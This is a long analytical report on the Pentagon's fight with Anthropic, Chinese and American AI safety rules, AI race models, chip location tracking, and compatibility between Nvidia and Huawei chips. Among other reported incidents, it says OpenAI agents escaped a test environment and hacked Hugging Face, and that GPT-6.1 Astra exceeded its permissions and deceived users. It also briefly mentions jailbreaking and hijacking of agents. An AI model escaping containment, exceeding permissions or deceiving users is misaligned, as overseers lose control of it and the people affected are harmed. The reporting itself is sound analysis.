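At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers did not raise them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. On 3 March he formally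 designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Rosen, officials had previously used one of these laws against vendors linked to adversaries, such as Huawei.

The government's case rests on reliability in wartime. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also complained that the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials phoned for permission at the time. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

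Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more general version of the argument for a think tank that supports the Pentagon. He says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders can't plan around. Trump and Hegseth added, in much angrier language, the democratic argument that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights.

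Anthropic replied that its limits were purely contractual, and that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or change or shut down a model already in use. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Officials' behaviour also weakened the sabotage argument. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work.

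The Pentagon's worry is more convincing about future versions of Claude than about the one it already had. Anthropic decides how to train each new model, and a military can't keep using an old one forever. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it, which should catch many unwelcome changes. In the one known case of safeguards getting in an agency's way, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

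The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". According to MeriTalk, her order blocks that designation and the wider bans but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

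The second designation was made under a 2018 procurement law, so only the federal appeals court in Washington can review it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's technology during a war.

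On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. It also disagreed with Lin, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

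Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not honest enforcement of a contract. CCIA, an American technology industry group, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling lets the government use a security law to dictate contract terms.

Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

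Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its switch to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but reportedly negotiated limits on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. The contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell how firm those limits are. If they are firm, the Pentagon agreed to roughly the same limits it had punished another company for wanting.

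Rosen argues that such limits belong in law, because a supplier's contract can't govern how an army uses AI. A Pentagon directive requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous weapons, but it is internal policy that the department can rewrite. She also points out that neither company's agreement forbids mass surveillance of foreigners. This matters to any government in Europe or Asia that prefers American AI because of its suppliers' ethics, since the best-known of these limits protect Americans.

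### Chinese and American safety rules

Chinese law regulates chatbots more heavily than American law does, but it mostly restricts the content they give the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or promotes discrimination. Providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion.

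A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, shows some of what the assessment involves. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

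China has done less about the dangers that worry many Western safety researchers, such as a model that helps build a biological weapon or evades human control. Official guidance discusses these risks, but companies don't have to follow it. In an interview cited by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies Chinese AI regulation, says the rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

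This may change. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that CAICT now invites companies every year to submit their models for testing, and that the authorities have begun building a national safety benchmark. The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and false statements, so even the new benchmark may have little to do with catastrophic risks.

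California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk that don't make developers register a chatbot or get official approval before launch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

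No federal statute requires a safety test before a frontier model's release. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, putting even the state rules at risk. Yet in June 2026 the same administration cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it doubted Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. It had the power to act as a strict regulator, but Anthropic had no published test to check the models against beforehand.

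| Constraint | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Public services must uphold "core socialist values" | No rule for public services, but federal agencies must buy "truth-seeking" models |
| Registration before launch | Required for services that could influence public opinion | Not required by federal law, SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| Labels on AI-generated content | National rule | No national rule, though California has passed a law for large providers |
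| Safety tests before launch | Required, mainly for content | No federal requirement |
| Public plans for catastrophic risk | Voluntary guidance | Required of large developers in California, and in New York from 2027 |

Whether China or the United States has "fewer safety constraints" depends on which dangers a person counts. Someone worried about fake images or harmful advice to the public could reasonably prefer China's rules, apart from their political censorship. California's law addresses AI-assisted weapons more fully than China's rules do, although the published plan it requires is fairly weak protection by itself.

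For a country that imports AI, whom these rules cover may matter more than what they require. China's 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a foreign company downloads and runs itself. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. A bank in Brazil that installs GLM-5.2 could therefore lack the main protections of both sets of rules, unless Brazil's own law provides similar ones.

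A rival system built on a Chinese model could still inherit some Chinese constraints through the model's training. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The weights can retain this censorship when the model is used abroad, but China's registration and incident-reporting requirements don't apply there.

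## Does dropping safety constraints help a rival win users or a race?

A lack of safeguards could help a rival AI stack by letting its developers take fewer precautions and move faster, or by attracting buyers who dislike the constraints on other products. Evidence for one effect is weak evidence for the other. Refusals can irritate users even if they took almost no time to train, and an extra month of testing delays a model without changing what customers see.

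### A race that punishes caution

The best-known model of the speed advantage comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its skill at building AI. It lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
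3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

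Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives its AI almost a 40% chance of working, and B will do so because letting A win would be worth nothing to it. A therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.5. B can't gain by following, because it could only match that score by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. A wins the race, but at that safety level there is an 80% chance of disaster.

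With an enmity of 0.5, A can stop at a safety level of 0.4. To win, B would have to lower its own safety level to just below 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win instead, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just as good on average, so B has no reason to undercut A. The chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

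B loses in both versions because the most capable team wins every equilibrium in the paper. Every team cuts corners under pressure, and the effects cancel out, so dropping precautions makes the winner more dangerous without changing who wins. B could only get ahead if A did not respond, for example because a law held A to a safety level of 0.6. This is why people who worry about a reckless rival often argue against constraints on their own side.

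How much the teams know about each other's progress also matters. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two teams, with µ set to 1 and capabilities drawn at random.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

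Nobody should take the zero literally, but in both columns the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A small cut in safety then gives a team only a small gain in its chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut safety a lot to stay ahead. At the lower enmity, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

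A state-backed rival would probably make this race worse. It adds a team, and when nobody knows anyone's capability, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% (again with enmity and µ at 1). If governments fund the rival because they distrust each other, enmity goes up too. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, even though it might seem to help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

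In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not running AI companies, so this is modest evidence about DeepSeek or OpenAI. But it suggests that the temptation to choose unsafe development is strongest for whoever is behind, and China is currently behind in AI models.

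### What if safety costs little?

The bleak results depend on the assumption that precautions lower a team's score (c − s). If precautions raised the score instead, every team would choose total safety, however much it hated its rivals. What matters, then, is how much a given precaution slows a team down, if at all.

The original model already has a parameter, µ, for how much safety reduces a team's score. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a higher µ means a team gives up a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety. With two teams, full knowledge and an enmity of 1, doubling µ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

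Later models describe in more detail what developers lose by being safe. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers advance over many rounds. Safe ones give up some of their payoff in each round and move at a speed of 1, while unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster. In the main version, a disaster hurts only the team that ignored the precautions, which gives a selfish developer more reason to be careful than it would have if the whole world shared the damage.

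*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers also sell products along the way. They split the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer may be caught, in which case nobody adopts its product. If unsafe development is twice as fast, an unsafe developer facing a safe competitor gets two-thirds of the market unless it is caught, while a safe developer facing the same competitor gets half. The safe developer therefore expects more sales when the chance of being caught is above 25%. This comparison leaves out the direct cost of precautions, which it assumes is small. A big enough prize for finishing first could still outweigh the extra sales.

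So the models' results differ mainly because of their assumptions about the resources safety requires and whether buyers can tell how safe a product is. Both are empirical questions, and the answers vary by precaution. A test that finds a bug before launch may save time overall, while software that monitors every action an agent takes uses computing power that could have gone into training.

Racing also reduces safety research, even if each developer follows the same safety rules as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that researchers can use today's AI systems to study safety. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for only half as long before the next one replaces it, so less safety research gets done at every level of capability.

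### The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long safety standards can delay a leading developer. Its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives a second reason for caution: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

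The precautions used computing power as well as time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules, which is the situation the race model describes.

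In September OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but also more likely to do things it had no permission to do. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI found high levels of deception.

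The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The claim is plausible, but it calls for some caution because OpenAI makes it while arguing for rules that would also bind its competitors.

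A month or two could decide a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic but would matter much less to DeepSeek, which was about eight months behind in April. Dropping precautions also can't make up for a shortage of chips. But a developer that is short of chips has a stronger reason to skip the monitoring, because a 20% overhead hurts it more than it hurts a developer with plenty.

Some of the delay in this case was ordinary quality control, so not all of it can be attributed to safety alone. An agent that deceives its user and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a company that released it early might have spent the following months dealing with customer complaints.

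### Chips that report where they are

A chip that reveals its location is the clearest current example of a product that some users would prefer without its constraints. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from sending advanced American AI chips to China.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported. The mechanism must reliably show whether the chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination. Exporting a covered chip without one would be illegal. The 2025 version also required exporters to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

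Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips themselves as possible mechanisms. Commerce would decide which to use. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner could move the chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the weakness is easy to see in the text.

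Location signals are the strictest option. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China.

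A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear further away than it is but never closer. Even without tampering, chips appear too far away, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and routers add delays. The system therefore needs servers fairly near the chips. Someone who extracted the secret key could still fool it by answering from a different device near the server. If someone unplugged the chip from the internet, the server would get no answer, and the authorities would know where to send an inspector but not where the chip had gone.

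The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not confirm his account and put nothing in writing.

The bill is close to becoming law. After a move in July to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip restrictions (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators released a text containing all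 three bills on 8 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it (the Swedish news site Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

The commercial objection is that foreign customers won't trust a chip that reports to American authorities and will buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued against building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips, saying they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. So a location check could become a reason, or an excuse, to reject American chips. But China already wanted to replace them, so its reaction is weak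 evidence of what a buyer in Brazil would do.

Supporters of the bill can reply that a legitimate customer loses very little. A location check doesn't slow the chip down or reveal what it is computing. The buyers most eager to avoid the check are those who aren't allowed to have the chip, and the bill is meant to stop sales to them. A legitimate customer could even benefit, because a chip that can prove it is still in São Paulo would weaken the case for the new licence requirement on exports to Brazil.

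Switching to Huawei also has major drawbacks. Huawei's factories face limits on chipmaking equipment, customers would have to move their software away from CUDA, and a government that dislikes American monitoring may not feel safer with a Chinese supplier. For most buyers over the next few years, a location check alone seems unlikely to outweigh these drawbacks.

The objection becomes stronger if buyers suspect that the location check could later be used to disable their chips. The March bill requires only a check of where a chip is, but a later law or software update could add a way to switch the chip off. Washington abruptly cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, so foreign ministries have reason to take that possibility seriously. A check that physically could not disable the chip would reassure buyers more than a promise not to disable it. If Commerce settles for inspections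 and paperwork, buyers will have much less to fear, but the rules will also do less to stop smugglers.

### The Clipper chip and export-grade encryption

Reber compared the proposals to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each kept half, so investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Companies didn't have to use Clipper, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the investigators' access while keeping the encryption. Few private customers wanted a Clipper phone, and by 1996 the project had effectively ended.

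American export rules of the same period weakened products that people did want. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations.

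Foreign companies offered stronger products instead. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, though not all were strong. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but the weak ciphers remained in a lot of software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using them.

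Like Clipper, the location check in the Chip Security Act would put something into a product for the government's benefit rather than the buyer's. The long life of export-grade encryption also suggests that a flaw in a mandatory location check could stay in data centres for years after Congress dropped the requirement.

But the differences favour supporters of location checks. Revealing roughly where a machine is intrudes less than exposing private conversations, as Clipper did. A location check also leaves a chip as fast as before, whereas export-grade encryption weakened the security customers were buying. Substitutes were also far easier to find in the 1990s. A few good programmers anywhere could write strong encryption and copy it for free, but making a competitive AI chip takes factories that China has struggled for years to equip. If Huawei could supply equally good chips in large numbers,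 the 1990s comparison would be much more worrying for Nvidia.

### Buyers who want stronger safeguards

Whether a constraint puts buyers off depends a good deal on whom it protects. Netscape's foreign customers wanted better protections than American rules allowed the company to sell them.

A bank that lets an AI agent handle customer accounts has good reason to want one that outsiders can't hijack as easily as American testers hijacked DeepSeek's in 2025, and a hospital has good reason to want a system that keeps to its instructions and doesn't leak patient records. These customers are paying partly for such safeguards. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it expects at least some customers or regulators to care.

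The same bank gains almost nothing directly when a model refuses to help design a virus. The refusal protects the public, and a hospital's research laboratory might find it a nuisance if the model also refuses legitimate questions. Commercial demand will therefore tend to support protection against hijacking and data leaks, but not necessarily against catastrophic misuse. A state-backed rival could offer its customers excellent security and still do little to protect everyone else.

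Some customers want fewer limits. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic to drop two of its usage restrictions, and other armies and police forces may want the same from their suppliers. A rival stack could appeal to them, but an American supplier can drop its usage policy as easily as a Chinese one can. Looser consumer products also carry risks. OpenAI shelved plans for an erotic chatbot after employees and investors raised concerns, Business Today (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. There may have been demand for the chatbot, but not enough to outweigh those concerns.

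Before buyers will pay more for a safe product, they also have to be able to tell it from an unsafe one. In the 2020 race model, an unsafe developer loses sales only if someone discovers that it is unsafe. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, and if a bank can't compare two models on safety, it will compare them on price, where Chinese models often win. Independent public testing would help a careful supplier more than further assurances from the supplier itself.

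Even a cautious bank may choose the model with weaker safeguards. It can download a cheap open-weight model, run it on its own computers to keep customer data in-house, and add its own filters and access controls. Those won't fix every weakness, particularly if instructions hidden in a document can still mislead the model. But the bank might reasonably prefer safeguards it controls to better ones that a foreign company or government could change.

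## How incompatible are American and Chinese AI chips and their software?

A customer who moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can keep a model's weights unchanged, because weights are only a long list of numbers. The software that uses those numbers to produce an answer is harder to move. Some of it runs on the new chip after a few small edits, but specialists have to rewrite other parts. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, is the best test so far of how much this matters, because engineers tried to run it on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from the first day.

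### From a line of Python to a chip

When a PyTorch program multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch checks which chip holds the data and calls a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on one type of chip.

Good kernels are hard to write. A chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from its main memory, so the kernel cuts the tables into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory beside the processing cores, and fetches the next tile while the cores work on the current one. The best size and order for the tiles depend on the chip.

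CUDA provides a language for writing kernels, libraries of prewritten kernels and debugging tools. Nvidia released it in 2007 as free but closed-source software, as McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* It ran on gaming cards that many people already owned, so developers had hardware to write for before there was a market for AI chips. Huawei has been developing CANN, a counterpart to CUDA for its Ascend chips, since at least 2019.

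PyTorch reaches CANN through Huawei's torch_npu plug-in. A developer whose code uses only standard operations may have to change little more than the name of the device, because Huawei has already written the kernels. But the plug-in is outside PyTorch's main codebase, and PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against it, so a routine update can break code on Ascend that still works on Nvidia.

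### Hand-tuned kernels and number formats

A model like DeepSeek's V4 would be very slow if it used only standard operations. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the design would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations. Each reads data from memory and writes a result back, so the chip would spend much of its time waiting for data. DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels, which perform several steps while the data is still in fast memory.

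When DeepSeek writes a new fused kernel, another chip's library has no ready equivalent. Developers using that chip can run the separate operations the kernel combines, which gives the right answer but more slowly, or they can write their own fused kernel. Each optimization for one chip therefore adds to the work of making the model fast on another.

Translating the commands isn't enough, because the chips divide their work differently. Huawei's Ascend 950 has "cube" cores for multiplying tables of numbers and "vector" cores for most other calculations, and each kind can run its own code. It also has small general-purpose processors, which Huawei uses for V4 to plan which core handles which part of the text. Comparable Nvidia software runs this planning on the server's main processor.

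Number formats cause a different problem. V4 stores the weights of its experts, which make up most of the model, in a four-bit format called FP4, and uses the eight-bit FP8 for much of the rest. At four bits each, 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes, half as much as at eight bits. To benefit from FP4, a chip needs circuits that handle it and kernels that use those circuits. Huawei's new chips have the circuits. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts one of these chips, the Ascend 950PR, at 2,000 trillion FP4 calculations a second.

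### Links between chips

V4 also depends heavily on the connections between chips. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks called experts, and it sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly move between them. DeepSeek spread the experts of its previous generation of models over 144 Nvidia chips to generate text, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

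DeepSeek worked out how fast the links need to be:

- The model represents each token as a list of h numbers. Passing a token through one expert takes 6hd calculations, where d is the width of the expert's inner layer.
- Sending the token to the expert takes one byte per number, and sending the result back takes two, which makes 3h bytes.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2d calculations per byte. For V4-Pro this is 6,144.

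A chip that performs 1,000 trillion calculations a second therefore needs links that carry about 163 gigabytes a second. Links faster than that add little, provided the software can calculate and send data at the same time.

DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel does this by dividing the experts into waves, so the chips can compute one wave while the tokens for the next are in transit. DeepSeek reports that the method ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines without it, and that it tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. But in April it published only the CUDA code, so other Ascend developers could read about the method but didn't get a working kernel.

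Code like this has to control the links between chips directly, and each company builds its own links. Nvidia's largest standard rack joins 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joined 384 weaker chips with optical cables, but Nvidia's rack did 2.6 times as much calculation per watt, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

Huawei's Ascend chips don't work in Nvidia racks, so the two systems are completely incompatible at the rack level. But customers hardly notice, because a company can run separate Nvidia and Huawei clusters behind the same API, as DeepSeek has done since V4's release.

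### DeepSeek V4 on release day

The fullest outside measurements come from SemiAnalysis, whose *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4-Pro from its first day. On recent Nvidia chips, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, mostly worked straight away.

Huawei was ready too, with tuned kernels, instructions and benchmark figures published the same day, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic from Ascend chips. Shan and colleagues concluded that only CUDA and CANN properly supported V4 at launch. Only CUDA had properly supported V3 and R1 when DeepSeek released them about a year earlier.

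Only AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, struggled. Its MI355X chip could not run V4 in the model's own number formats, so the testers had to use a larger version entirely in FP8. They got one or two tokens a second for each user, much slower than most people read. In many places, AMD's software used separate PyTorch operations where it needed fused kernels.

How well a chip ran V4 on release day depended on whether its maker had prepared, not on whether the chip was American or Chinese. Huawei had an unusual advantage because DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind. A model from a developer that ignored Huawei would be a harder test of those chips.

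New models need new work on every chip, including those of Nvidia, the market leader. A kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own program for running models, worked only if h was 4,096, as it is in V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. V4-Pro uses 7,168, so the program stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the error but left the kernel as it was. For more than a week, the program ran without crashing but gave nonsensical answers, until SemiAnalysis wrote a fix.

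Much less evidence exists about China's other AI chips, from companies such as Cambricon and Hygon. Chinese chips don't share a single standard, so a kernel written for Ascend won't run on a Cambricon chip. DeepSeek describes its Ascend software as an example for other chipmakers to follow, which suggests that those chipmakers still have much of this work to do.

### How speeds changed afterwards

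| Chip | On release day | Change by early June |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt | Nearly 500,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Ran V4 in its own number formats | Speed tripled in less than a week |
| AMD MI355X | One or two tokens a second per user | Throughput rose more than 100-fold |
| Huawei Ascend | Ran V4 with tuned kernels | Not reported |

AMD's hundredfold gain took less than a month and came almost entirely from replacing the fallback operations with proper kernels. It mainly shows how bad the starting point was, but also how quickly a competent team can fix such a problem. By the end, the MI355X beat Nvidia's older H200 in some conditions, though not Nvidia's newest systems. The B200's gain also came from software alone.

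The links between chips also mattered. The best results came from Nvidia's GB300 racks, which keep all the traffic between experts on fast links among 72 chips. Ordinary B200 servers connect only eight chips with fast links and send the remaining traffic over a slower network.

The missing Huawei figures are a serious gap. In June, SemiAnalysis had speed measurements for Ascend but was saving them for a later comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. Support on release day is evidence that Huawei's software worked, but it doesn't show whether it was as fast or cheap as Nvidia's.

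On 1 December DeepSeek disclosed that Ascend 950 chips running a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream of text, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That is fast enough for almost any user. But the sample covered two hours of DeepSeek's own traffic, and the system had already processed and stored most of the input, so the figure is weak evidence of how Huawei compares with Nvidia.

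### Training is still harder than running a model

Training a model makes greater demands than inference, which means running a finished model. In training, most operations need a second kernel that works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. Thousands of chips may also have to stay synchronized for weeks.

Rounding makes errors harder to find. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but also round, so two correct kernels that add in different orders can give slightly different results. DeepSeek wrote kernels that always add in the same order, and it checks some of its newer kernels bit for bit against hand-written CUDA versions. An engineer who moves training to another chip may have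 to work out whether a small discrepancy is harmless rounding or a bug that will ruin the model.

The public evidence that Huawei's chips can train large models is limited. In June the Shenzhen city government said that 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had handled the full post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an existing model, which in this case had already been pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens of data.

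DeepSeek said in September that it had shown its kernel-writing method works on Nvidia's chips, and that the method now covers most of the operations used to train the V4 models. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of V4's training ran on Nvidia's chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a bolder claim that Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

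Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in July, as Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Huawei does not expect customers to use its systems widely for training until 2027, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

### Developers and market share

Activity is a better way to compare the CUDA and CANN communities than headcounts, because someone who registered for an account may never have written a kernel. When McMahon looked at the two companies' forums in 2025, Nvidia's CUDA page had several discussions only days old, while the newest posts on Huawei's CANN pages dated from January. One intern who had worked with Ascend chips for six months called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" and complained that solutions were hard to find online. A commenter on the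 intern's post guessed that CANN would not be mature until 2027.

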